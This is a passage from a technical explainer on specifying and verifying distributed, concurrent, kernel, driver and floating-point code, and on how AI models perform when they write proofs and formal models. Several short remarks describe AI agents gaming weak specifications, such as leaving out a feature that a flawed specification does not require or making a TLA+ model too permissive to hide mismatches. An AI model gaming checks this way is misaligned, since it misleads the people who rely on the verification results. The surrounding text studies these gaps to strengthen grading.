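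Verdi also had the bug that the temporary file prevents. It regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. The last bug in the table is unusual because the crash happened in code generated from the verified program. The proof covered what the function computed, but not how much memory it used.

IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but because of a bug in its specification, this wasn't required. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and Dafny still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee, and added a comment to make that clear. An AI model graded against the same specification could leave the feature out and still pass.

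The worst bug in the tools was in a program that ran Dafny on each file and read its output. If the underlying solver crashed, the program reported success, even for incorrect code.

After more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the machines coordinate. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The comparison is rough, because those systems are much larger and have many more users, but protocols are notoriously hard to get right. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no shim-layer bugs. Its proof also showed that every message fits into a network packet, a limit that caused trouble in Verdi.

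Assumptions that can't be proved can still be tested. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that repeat and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and return false errors. They also built tools that test the verifier and the specification. Together, these tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A benchmark builder could test an environment model in the same way before using it for grading.

### Payment services and browsers

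A disk is easier to describe than a commercial payment service. The disk model of Chen and colleagues has three operations, and its assumptions hold for many makes of disk. A payment service may have hundreds of operations, which its owner describes in prose and can change at any time. Its responses also depend on things the caller can't see, such as fraud checks and the customer's bank.

Missing replies cause the most trouble. Suppose a shop asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply. Either the charge failed, or it succeeded and the reply was lost. If the shop tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it doesn't, it may never be paid. Many services let the caller attach a key to each request and promise to carry out requests with the same key only once. The environment model can include this promise as a rule, but it must also include the exceptions, such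 as the service deleting keys after a certain time. If the company later shortens that time, the proof will still pass the verifier, but the model will no longer match the real service.

Some useful properties don't depend on how the service behaves. A verifier can check that the shop's program never sends two charges with different keys for the same order, because this concerns only the messages the program sends. Checking that customers pay exactly once requires the full model of the service.

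Browsers have public standards, but these are very long, and browsers don't follow them identically. What appears on the screen also depends on the window size, the installed fonts and the user's extensions. A verifier can prove that a program produces a particular page description, but proving that a button is visible and works would require a model of the browser. Nearly every new browser version could make that model out of date.

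## What does a specification of concurrent or distributed software say?

A concurrent program has several threads, or strands of execution, that run at once and share memory. A distributed program runs on several machines that exchange messages. The specifications of the transfer and the file save assumed that nothing else accessed the data while the function ran. Without that assumption, an ordinary postcondition can be false even when the code is correct.

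Suppose an account holds 100, and thread A deposits 30 while thread B deposits 20. Each deposit reads the balance, then writes the new one. These four steps can happen in six orders:

| Order of steps | Number of orders | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit finishes before the other starts | 2 | 150 |
| Both threads read 100, then A writes before B | 2 | 120 |
| Both threads read 100, then B writes before A | 2 | 130 |

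Four of the six orders lose a deposit. The programmer can fix this by making each deposit atomic, meaning that no other thread can act in the middle of it. But the usual postcondition, that the new balance is the old one plus the amount, is then too strong and can still fail. If B's deposit happens just before A's function returns, the balance is 150, but the postcondition requires 130. The specification has to describe whole executions, meaning sequences of steps by all the threads. Tests sample very few of these, since two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

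A narrower requirement is that the program has no data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes, and nothing coordinates them. In C, a program with a data race has undefined behaviour. Rust's ownership rules exclude data races from safe code, so the compiler checks this property without a written specification. The property is too weak for the deposits, because a program whose read and write are each atomic has no data race but can still lose money.

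### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A lock lets one thread at a time use some shared data, and its main safety property is mutual exclusion, which means that two threads never hold the lock at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every thread that takes the lock eventually releases it.

A recording of a run can show that a safety property was broken, for example by capturing two threads holding the same lock at once, but no finite recording can show that a liveness property was broken, because a thread that has not released the lock might still do so later. Tests therefore check a substitute, such as whether the thread releases the lock within ten seconds.

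A program that does nothing satisfies a specification that contains only safety properties. For example, a lock that no thread can ever take satisfies mutual exclusion. Liveness proofs usually need a fairness assumption, such as that the operating system keeps giving every thread a chance to run. Even then, a simple spinlock, in which waiting threads retry until the lock is free, doesn't guarantee that a particular thread ever gets it, because other threads may always be faster.

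### Linearizability

Many shared objects should behave as if operations on them ran one at a time. Linearizability makes this precise. Each operation must appear to take effect at one instant between its call and its return, and the results must be those that a single-threaded object would give if the operations ran in the order of those instants.

Take a register that stores one number, initially 0. Client A calls "write 1" at time 0, and the call returns at time 10. Client B reads the register from time 2 to 4 and again from 6 to 8. B can get four pairs of results:

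| First read | Second read | When the write could take effect | Linearizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | at time 9 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | at time 5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | at time 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | never | no |

In the last row, the first read is acceptable only if the write takes effect before time 4, and the second only if the write takes effect after time 6. So one client's results can together rule out an execution even though each result is acceptable alone.

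Linearizability lets a team keep its single-threaded specification. The deposit's postcondition is right again if "old" and "new" refer to the balance just before and just after the instant when the deposit takes effect. The definition doesn't require any call to return, so a server that never answers is linearizable, and a full specification also needs a liveness property. Linearizability is too strong for some databases, which deliberately return slightly outdated values to answer faster. Their specifications must state how outdated a value may be.

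### State machines and inductive invariants

Leslie Lamport's language TLA+ describes a system as a state machine. A TLA+ model consists of variables, their starting values and a list of actions, each of which is one atomic step. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Oracle among the companies that use it. Its uses include checking databases such as CosmosDB and MongoDB, the synchronization code of operating system kernels, and the rules that keep processor caches consistent.

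Their simplest example is a spinlock from Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust. The model records whether the lock is taken and what each thread is doing. It has three actions:

- An idle thread starts trying to get the lock.
- A trying thread takes the lock if it is free, and otherwise keeps trying.
- The thread that holds the lock frees it and becomes idle.

The model checker TLC can visit every reachable state of such a model. With two threads, the model has 14 reachable states, and none has both threads holding the lock. This check covers only two threads, and the number of states grows quickly as threads are added.

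A proof for any number of threads needs an inductive invariant, the counterpart of a loop invariant. It must hold at the start, and every action must preserve it. Mutual exclusion alone is not inductive. For example, it is true in a state where thread 1 holds the lock but the lock's variable is marked free. Thread 2 can then take the lock as well, which violates mutual exclusion. The real system never reaches this state, but the invariant must exclude it for the proof to succeed.

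The missing clause is that the variable is marked taken exactly when some thread holds the lock. With both clauses, a thread can take the lock only if no thread holds it, so exactly one thread holds it afterwards. When that thread frees the lock, no thread holds it and the variable is marked free. Finding such clauses is often the hardest part of verifying a protocol.

A proof or check of this kind is about the model. It leaves open whether the running code behaves as the model does.

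### Refinement from protocol to code

IronFleet and Verdi, two projects from 2015, closed that gap by refinement. IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, has three layers: a short state machine of what clients see, the protocol the machines follow, and the code each machine runs. Dafny checks that each layer does only what the layer above allows. One of IronFleet's systems, IronKV, spreads a table of keys and values over several machines, but IronKV's top layer describes a single table.

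The proof must relate the state of all the machines to that one table. Suppose machine 1 stores the value 5 for key *x* and moves the key to machine 2. The value of *x* in the abstract table is the value held by the machine responsible for *x*, or the value in the message while the key is in transit. Sending the message therefore doesn't change the table. When a client then sets *x* to 7 on machine 2, the table changes from 5 to 7, as it should.

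If the network delivers the message with the 5 again and machine 2 accepts it, the table goes back from 7 to 5 although no client asked for that, and the refinement proof fails. IronKV numbers its messages so that a machine can ignore repeats.

Verdi, from the University of Washington, lets a programmer prove a system correct on a reliable network, then apply a ready-made, verified transformation that makes it handle faults such as lost or repeated messages. The Verdi team also proved that its implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps identical logs on several machines, is linearizable. Verdi's proofs cover safety, while IronFleet's also cover liveness.

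*Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that developers had to write these proofs by hand, finding the invariants and proving them inductive. Later tools find some invariants automatically. Both projects still rely on an environment model for the network and the disk, and most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found came from such models.

### Threads that share memory

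Concurrent separation logic extends the logic of points-to assertions to threads. Each thread owns some memory that no other thread can access. An invariant describes the shared memory. A thread may open the invariant for one atomic step and must make it true again by the end of that step.

Iris, the best-known framework of this kind, runs inside Rocq. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Aarhus University first released it in 2015, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026). Researchers have since used Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library, storage systems and distributed programs.

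For the two deposits, an invariant that says only that the account holds some number would not determine the total. The proof therefore adds ghost state, two proof-only numbers *a* and *b* that record how much threads A and B have each deposited so far. Each thread may change only its own number. The invariant is that the balance equals 100 + *a* + *b*.

An atomic deposit by A raises the balance and *a* together, so it preserves the invariant. We can then conclude that *a* is 30, whatever B has done. When both threads have finished, *a* is 30 and *b* is 20, so the balance is 150. The faulty deposit can't be proved correct, because if B deposits 20 after A has read 100, A's write sets the balance to 130, while the invariant requires 150.

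What callers can conclude depends on how much the ghost state records. *Iris in Lean* (De Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) presents a counter that threads increase without a lock. The function reads a number *n*, stores *n* + 1 if the counter still holds *n*, and otherwise starts again. The specification gives each caller a lower bound on the counter. That is enough for a caller who needs the counter never to decrease, but it can't be used to prove that the total is 2 after two threads each add 1.

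Researchers have mostly used Iris to prove safety properties. The theorem for a sorting example by de Medeiros and colleagues guarantees that the program never gets stuck on an invalid operation and that its result is correct if it finishes. A version that ran forever would satisfy the theorem, which matters for grading because an endless loop is easy to write. The proof also depends on the formal definition of the programming language. Their examples use HeapLang, a small research language in which all threads see writes to memory in the same order, which real processors often don't guarantee.

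Verus applies the same idea to Rust with an SMT solver. The programmer describes a protocol as a state machine whose state is divided into ghost tokens that threads own. In the deposit example, *a* and *b* would be tokens. Verus checks that each step of the protocol preserves the invariant, and that each atomic operation in the code comes with a ghost update that the protocol allows. The proof still depends on the solver and the assumed specifications of the atomic operations being correct.

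### Anvil, a liveness specification for working software

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on many machines. A user describes what should be running, such as three copies of a database, and a program called a controller repeatedly compares the cluster with this description and corrects any differences. In a typical bug, the controller crashes partway through a correction and never finishes it after restarting. Safety properties can't rule this out, because they only require that the controller never do anything bad, and a controller that does nothing meets that requirement.

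Xudong Sun, Tianyin Xu and colleagues built Anvil, a Verus framework for verifying controllers, and presented it in 2024. Its main property, which they call eventually stable reconciliation, must hold for every description *d*:

□ desire(*d*) ⇝ □ match(*d*)

The square means "from now on, always", and the arrow means "leads to". If the user's description becomes *d* and stays that way, the cluster must eventually match *d* and keep matching it. Without the left square, no controller could meet the specification, because a user might change the description faster than the controller can act. Without the right square, a controller could reach the described state, then undo it, and still meet the specification.

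Anvil verifies Kubernetes controllers for three real applications, including the coordination service ZooKeeper. Its proofs show that if the requested state stops changing, the controller eventually makes the cluster match it and keeps it that way. They assume a model of Kubernetes, and also that crashes and failed requests eventually stop. The property sets no time limit and doesn't restrict what the controller does in the meantime. If the definition of "match" doesn't mention stored data, a controller could delete a database, build three empty copies and still meet the specification. VeruSAGE-Bench includes proofs from Anvil among its tasks.

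### AI models on concurrent proofs

*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test, a benchmark of concurrent Verus code. It has 75 focused tasks from four open-source projects, including a memory allocator and the library that verifies parts of Asterinas. The model must restore the ghost code around an atomic operation in 42 of them, and the proof that a protocol step preserves the invariant in the other 33. Another 17 tasks remove all the selected proofs from a module at once. The model may not change the program or the specification, and a separate checker looks for cheating.

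Ribeiro and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in four coding agents, with 20 minutes per task:

| Tasks | Number | Solved by each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 75 | 56 to 64 (75–85%) |
| Full module | 17 | 5 to 8 (29–47%) |

The full-module tasks reuse the proofs from the focused ones, so the lower success rate on them suggests that the models have trouble making several connected repairs at once. The seven focused tasks that all four agents failed concerned atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved five of those seven, but only one of the seven full-module tasks that were still unsolved. Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the VeriContest proofs, was not tested on these tasks. The solutions were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

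Kan and colleagues report a much higher success rate, though the model took far more time. They removed the proofs from Iris's four core modules and let Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite them, with up to thirty retries and error messages from Rocq. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard library, including its locks.

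The original proofs are public, although Kan and colleagues say the new ones differ from them except where a proof is trivial. They also gave the model 72 lemmas from Iris that nobody had yet proved in Lean, though Rocq versions of that material existed, and it proved those too. In all these tests, experts had already divided the problem into lemmas and stated each one, and in VerusWeave they had also designed the protocol and its invariants. The results are therefore evidence about writing proofs and don't show whether a model can specify a concurrent program.

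### AI models that write the specification

SysMoBench tests part of that ability. The model receives the source code of a real system and must write a TLA+ model of it. There are eleven systems, from the Asterinas spinlock to the implementation of Raft in Etcd, a database that Kubernetes uses. The benchmark checks the syntax, whether TLC can run the model, whether the model agrees with recordings of the real program, and whether it satisfies a list of invariants. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had these scores when working from the code alone:

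| Check | Spinlock (213 lines) | Etcd's Raft (2,159 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 100% | 100% |
| Runs without errors | 100% | 25% |
| Agrees with the real program | 100% | 8% |
| Satisfies the invariants | 100% | 69% |

The 69% shows little by itself, because a model can satisfy many safety invariants by never doing anything or by describing a different system. Across all the systems, the AI-written models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties, often because of missing or wrong fairness assumptions.

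The team later reran the benchmark with newer language models. According to *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+?*, published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, the leading models averaged about 46% on agreement with the program and 41% on invariants. They often reproduced a textbook protocol instead of modeling the actual code. In ZooKeeper's leader election, for example, a server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. Claude Sonnet's specification added new votes to a set without removing the old ones, so a server that changed its vote could be counted twice.

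Writing correct TLA+ from an English description is even harder. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found in *TLA+-Bench* that the strongest model they tested was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was also given the names the specification should use.

Agents with tools do much better. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, run with Claude Opus 4.8, that writes a TLA+ model of a system, compares it with the running code, and uses it to look for bugs. SIGOPS reports that Specula gets full marks on SysMoBench for agreement and invariants, though the same team built the agent and the benchmark.

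Specula checks AI-written models in two ways because a model can be too strict or too permissive. If the model forbids something the real program does, a recording of the program exposes the error. An agent can hide that error by making the model too permissive, for instance by letting a machine vote for any candidate. Every recording then fits the model, but TLC finds that the model can break the protocol's rules. Specula also looks for evidence of what each system is meant to guarantee. The textbook rule for Raft, that a committed entry is in permanent storage, would be too strong for MongoDB, which can be set to report an entry as committed once most machines have it in memory.

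Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. The team reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68 by the time of the paper. Specula doesn't prove that any of the systems is correct, because model checking covers limited configurations and recordings cover only some runs.

### Why benchmarks leave concurrency out

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built *Vero* by translating existing software into 43 multi-file Lean projects. They say the main class missing from it is concurrent or temporal protocols, because the original formal versions of these would not fit into a Lean scaffold of moderate size. The scaffold is the set of fixed definitions and specifications that each task supplies.

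A sorting task needs only definitions of "in order" and "rearrangement", while a task about threads needs a formal account of how threads interleave and what they own, plus a logic for reasoning about it. Iris, one such logic, has more than four thousand lemmas in its core alone. The Lean version of Iris by de Medeiros and colleagues, which is complete except for one feature, could now supply the logic as a library. A grader would still have to connect it to the language in which the AI writes its code, because HeapLang is not a language for everyday software.

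Material for concurrent tasks is also scarce. Ribeiro and colleagues found few public projects that use Verus's concurrency features, so they added teaching examples to their set. Checking the specification takes more work too. Xie and colleagues could test theirs on thousands of wrong outputs, but someone building concurrent tasks needs wrong executions, such as one where the register returns 1 and then 0.

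Vero contains some properties of this kind, including six of the 23 specifications for a savings contract that runs on a blockchain. All eight combinations of model and task type proved the same 17 specifications, each about a single call, and failed to prove the other six, each about every state the blockchain can reach or a whole execution. One of the six requires the contract's own record of its balance to match the blockchain's whenever no payment is pending. Proving it takes an inductive invariant, which can't be established by examining a single call alone.

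## Can operating system kernels, drivers and other hardware-facing code be specified?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware. It decides which program runs next, which memory each program may use and which program may control a device. Most proofs about other software assume the kernel works correctly. A proof about the kernel needs an environment model of the processor, the memory and the devices. Good models are far more common for processors than for devices.

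### seL4, layer by layer

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does as little as possible and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs that it keeps apart. It has about 10,000 lines of C, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its developers completed the first proof in July 2009, after 11 person-years of work. They used Isabelle/HOL, an interactive prover like Rocq and Lean.

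*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel in three layers. The abstract specification defines what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does to the kernel's state, and how the kernel reacts to events such as device interrupts. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers first wrote it as a Haskell program, which they could run on a simulated machine, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The lowest layer is the C code, which they wrote by hand for speed. Two refinement proofs connect the layers and show that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows.

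The scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, shows the difference between the layers. In the 2009 version, they looked roughly like this:

| Layer | Which thread runs next |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready to run |
| Executable specification | The first ready thread in the highest-priority queue that has one |
| C code | The same thread, found by following pointers through linked lists |

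Most of the work is proving that the kernel preserves its invariants. The scheduler's queues, for example, are doubly linked lists, and a proof about the scheduler alone can't show that they stay intact, because any other part of the kernel could damage a list through a stray pointer. Klein and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the properties they prove concern preserving invariants.

A kernel can match its specification even if the specification is bad, so the seL4 team also proved three security properties of the specification itself. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, describes them in *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, availability means that it can't interfere with another program's use of resources, and confidentiality means that it can't learn information without authorisation.

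Confidentiality doesn't automatically carry over from a specification to the code that refines it. Suppose the abstract specification lets the kernel run any ready thread. A kernel that runs thread 1 when a secret bit is 0 and thread 2 when it is 1 satisfies the specification, but anyone who can see which thread runs learns the bit. The developers had to remove such open choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality. The proof also depends on the system's configuration. If an administrator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly let them use that access.

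The original proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. A later tool checks that the kernel's machine code matches the meaning that the proof gives the C code. The kernel is compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler that is far too large to verify, so the tool checks GCC's output for this one program. CompCert's proof, by contrast, covers every program that CompCert compiles.

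### What remains outside the proof

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining gaps. With the limits that Heiser describes, they are:

| Assumption or limit | Status |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | Removed on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, where the tool checks the machine code |
| Hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | Remains |
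| The boot code sets up the kernel correctly (about 1,200 lines) | Remains, although the team verified an earlier version against an executable specification |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Remains |
| Devices that write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel | Remains |
| Only one processor core runs the kernel | Remains, with work in progress on several cores |
| Programs don't leak secrets through timing | Never covered |

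Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, was still extending the proofs in 2026. It completed the correctness proof of seL4's real-time version on RISC-V in June and the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm in August (Proofcraft, 2026).

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own count, but its release notes do describe defects in unverified code. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a crash that could occur on older Arm processors when the kernel tried to clean the cache for memory that was no longer mapped. The proofs assume that cache operations don't affect the kernel's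 behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. For the next release, the developers audited the code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems.

### A page table

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones by looking them up in a page table. The kernel writes this table in memory. Memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes.

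The abstract view of a page table is a map from virtual page numbers to physical page numbers, with permissions. Suppose a program asks to map virtual page 515 to physical page 7, with permission to write. The postcondition is that the new map equals the old one plus the writable entry 515 → 7. Because it compares whole maps, it also requires every other entry to stay unchanged.

The code changes numbers in memory. In a simplified version of the format that Intel and AMD processors use, there are two levels of tables with 512 entries each. Page 515 is 1 × 512 + 3, so its translation goes through entry 1 of the top table and entry 3 of a second table. Each entry combines a physical page number, multiplied by 4,096, with 1 for "valid" and 2 for "writable". To translate the address 2,109,540, which is byte 100 of page 515, the processor does the following:

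1. It reads entry 1 of the top table and finds 20,483, which is 5 × 4,096 + 3. The second table is therefore in physical page 5.
2. It reads entry 3 of that table and finds 28,675, which is 7 × 4,096 + 3. The data is therefore in physical page 7, and the program may write to it.
3. It adds the 100 bytes and gets the physical address 7 × 4,096 + 100 = 28,772.

The environment model defines this walk as a mathematical function of memory. Applying the function to every virtual page number gives a map, and the theorem is that the kernel's writes change this map exactly as the postcondition requires. The proof needs an invariant that no two entries of the top table lead to the same second table. If entry 2 also led to physical page 5, the write that maps page 515 would map page 1,027 as well.

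The order of the writes matters too, because the processor can read the tables at any moment. The map must be acceptable after every write, much as a file system must be recoverable after every disk write. If the second table doesn't exist yet, the kernel takes a free page for it and must clear that page before linking it to the top table. Otherwise, a leftover 36,867 in entry 4 would map page 516 to physical page 9, which may hold another program's data.

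Removing a mapping also involves the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache where the processor keeps recent translations. If the kernel deletes the entry for page 515 and gives physical page 7 to another program, the first program may still reach physical page 7 through the old translation. A verifier would accept this unsafe code if its model had no TLB. The model must therefore allow the processor to use either the table or any translation still in the TLB. The proof that page 515 is inaccessible then fails until the programmer adds the instruction that removes the old translation.

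NRKernel, a project that verifies page-table code in Verus for a research operating system, uses a specification of this kind and includes the TLB in its model. seL4's developers verified their page-table code but assumed that TLB management was correct. The seL4 kernel also reaches its own memory through the page table, so a mistake in the table could change what every later line of C does. The developers proved conditions that should prevent this, but the seL4 Foundation says readers must trust the team to have found all of them.

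Hiding the bits behind a map also makes it possible to verify a kernel in pieces. CertiKOS, a kernel verified at Yale in Rocq, consists of many thin layers. Once one layer is proved to implement the map, the layers above use only the map. CertiKOS's developers used an extended version of CompCert, so their theorems apply to the assembly code. They also verified a version that runs on several processor cores. Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so dividing a kernel into parts could save a lot of work in theory. But he adds that seL4 is too small and its functions too interdependent to divide well.

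Atmosphere, a microkernel from 2025, is written in Rust and verified in Verus. Its specification, like seL4's, describes each system call as a change to an abstract state. An SMT solver does much of the proof, so the trusted base includes the solver as well as the Rust compiler. VeruSAGE-Bench takes some of its proof tasks from Atmosphere and NRKernel.

### Why drivers lag behind

Someone who verifies a kernel can start from a formal description of the processor. RISC-V's official model is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and seL4's machine-code check uses formal descriptions of Arm and RISC-V instructions. Heiser points out that no proof shows that actual chips follow these descriptions. A device driver operates a piece of hardware, such as a network card, but its writer often has only a prose manual and a list of errata, the faults that the manufacturer has found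 since the chip went on sale.

Suppose a network card sends packets from a list in memory. Each item has the address of a packet and a flag that marks the item as ready. The driver must write the address before it sets the flag, or the card may read the previous address and send the wrong data. The postcondition "the item contains the new address and the flag is set" holds in either order, so it can't catch this mistake.

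A driver's specification needs a model in which the card may read an item from the list at any time after the driver sets the item's flag. The model must also allow the processor to reorder the writes of the item and the flag. To write the model, someone must learn from the card's manual when the card reads the list, which register writes restart it and how long the driver must wait after a reset. A rule such as "wait 10 milliseconds" needs a model with a clock, which most program verifiers lack.

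The same kind of hardware can also behave differently on different chips. Intel's VT-d is a unit that controls which memory each device can reach. The seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* lists two chipsets on which the developers tested it, and warns that on others the kernel may hang while starting or behave strangely afterwards. Chip makers can stop publishing timing information. Heiser's group calculated the longest time each kernel operation could take on an older Arm processor, but the analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing how long instructions take. The group has since repeated it for open-source RISC-V processors.

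A narrower specification, which avoids some of these problems, requires only that a driver never make its device read or write memory outside the driver's own buffers. Units such as VT-d can enforce this rule while the system runs, so even a faulty driver can't damage the rest of the system. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that no verified version of seL4 covers these units. The Foundation says that on a system without such a unit, the kernel's proof applies only if someone has verified the drivers of all devices that write directly to memory.

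Smaller drivers may make that practical. The Ethernet driver in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Heiser reports that, based on early attempts, verifying LionsOS components of this size with automatic tools looks feasible. Researchers have verified a few drivers, including a serial port driver in the CertiKOS project and an Ethernet driver in Pancake, a small language designed for verification. In each case, they had to write the model of the device themselves.

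### AI agents and whole operating systems

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have applied specifications to whole operating systems without formal proof. One of their tools, FM-Agent, finds bugs using English specifications written by a language model. When the model writes a specification from a faulty function, it tends to describe the fault as intended, so Ding and colleagues have it derive the specification mainly from the code that calls the function. For example, a C compiler's function for recognising keywords rejected any word that began with a letter outside a fixed list, so it missed the keyword "nullptr". A specification written from the function treated this rejection as correct, while one written from its callers required the function to recognise every C keyword.

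The model then reasons through each function step by step, and another stage tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers the suspected bug. The team tried this on VibeOS, an operating system that a programmer built with the coding agent Claude Code. FM-Agent found 23 bugs in its 15,000-line kernel. Four corrupted memory or overflowed the stack, and two caused endless loops. Another bug was in a network function that divided its time limit by 10 milliseconds to get the number of times to check for a reply, so any limit below 10 milliseconds gave zero checks and an immediate failure.

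These results are less certain than those for the compiler, whose output the team could compare with GCC's. VibeOS had no such reference, so the tests compared its behaviour with specifications the model had written. A wrong specification could therefore lead to a false bug report. FM-Agent analyses only sequential code, so it can't check how a kernel handles several processor cores or badly timed interrupts.

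*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates an operating system from a specification. It extends SYSSPEC, the structured English that Liu and colleagues used for a file system. Each module lists what it requires from the hardware separately from what it requires from other modules, so the hardware requirements serve as an informal environment model. An agent extracted the specification from xv6's existing code, and a developer reviewed it. From about 8,000 lines of specification, OSFoundry produced 13,000 lines of C in 259 modules. The system starts on an emulated RISC-V computer and passes all 70 of xv6's functional tests.

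GPT-5.4 also compared each module with the original and judged all 259 equivalent, whether GPT-5.4 itself or Qwen3.6-Plus had written them. This is weaker evidence than the proof Kaashoek and Zeldovich obtained for the same kernel, because a model's judgment can be wrong and both models had probably seen xv6 in training.

The Linux part of the experiment used eleven recent bug fixes, all newer than the model, GPT-5.5. OSFoundry completed nine, and the coding agent Codex, using the same model, completed five. A language model again judged the result for tasks without a test. Both systems failed on a fix for NTFS, the Windows file system. In certain NTFS records, a name must begin immediately after a fixed 26-byte header, but OSFoundry's specification required only that the name begin somewhere inside the record. In a 40-byte record, it therefore allowed a name to begin at byte 30, and the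 kernel would stay within the record but read the name from the wrong place. A formal proof that the code met this specification would have succeeded despite the error.

Anthropic tested how much such a missing rule matters by having Claude Mythos 5 search for 21 known bugs in software libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The model searched by writing informal proofs of correctness. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule that the code broke, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. Recent models remembered many of the older bugs, which may have raised both numbers. Anthropic also had models review hardware-facing code, and they found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could have let unverified firmware run.

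## What can a specification demand of floating-point code?

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point numbers, fixes the result of every basic operation down to the last bit. But a numerical program usually can't meet the obvious specification of returning the exact mathematical answer, because it rounds almost every result.

### Why 0.1 + 0.2 isn't 0.3

The most common floating-point type, double precision, stores a number as 53 binary digits, a sign and a power of two. One tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest number it can. It also rounds the result of each addition:

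| Number | Value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 as stored | 0.10000000000000000555… |
| 0.2 as stored | 0.20000000000000001110… |
| Exact sum of the two stored numbers | 0.30000000000000001665… |
| Sum that the computer returns | 0.30000000000000004441… |
| 0.3 as stored | 0.29999999999999998890… |

The exact sum lies halfway between two neighbouring doubles. The standard requires the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the larger. The result is correct under the standard, but a test of whether it equals 0.3 gives "false".

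Suppose an addition function has the postcondition that its result equals *x* + *y*, where "+" means addition of real numbers. For some inputs, no double satisfies this, so the specification is too strong and every correct program fails it. A verifier can avoid this by treating the program's variables as real numbers. Dafny's `real` type works this way, and compiled Dafny programs calculate with exact fractions. The postcondition can then be proved, but the proof no longer applies if somebody rewrites the program with floating-point numbers, because their arithmetic rounds.

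### Four kinds of requirement

The strictest specification defines the result as a particular sequence of rounded operations and requires the code to match it bit for bit. Adding 1, 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0 in double precision, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. Adding the last two numbers first gives the right answer, 1, but a specification that fixes the left-to-right order rejects a program that does this. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) gives a similar example for *ax* + *b*, which many processors can compute with one rounding instead of two. For some inputs, one rounding gives the exact answer while two give 0.

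An error bound is a looser specification that requires the result to be within a stated distance of the exact answer, so it accepts any order of operations that is accurate enough.

For some problems, even a good method can't stay close to the exact answer. The equations *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001 have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 makes the solution *x* = 0, *y* = 2. A program that returns 0 and 2 for the original equations is off by 1 in both values, but it has exactly solved a problem in which one number differs by 0.0001. Numerical analysts call a method backward stable if its result is always the exact answer to a slightly changed problem. This is often the fairest requirement, since the inputs may come from measurements with errors at least as large as those changes.

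The specification can also list properties of the result without fixing its value. An exponential function, for instance, should never return a negative number, and a larger input should never give a smaller result. A function that always returns 0 has both properties, so these two are too weak alone, but properties like them do catch real errors. The usual formula for an average, (*a* + *b*)/2, returns infinity when both numbers are 1.5 × 10³⁰⁸, because their sum exceeds the largest double. A postcondition that the average lies between *a* and *b* rules this out.

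### An error bound for a sum

Most error bounds start from the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, in which each operation returns the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is some number no larger in size than *u*. In double precision, *u* is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adding three numbers from left to right then gives

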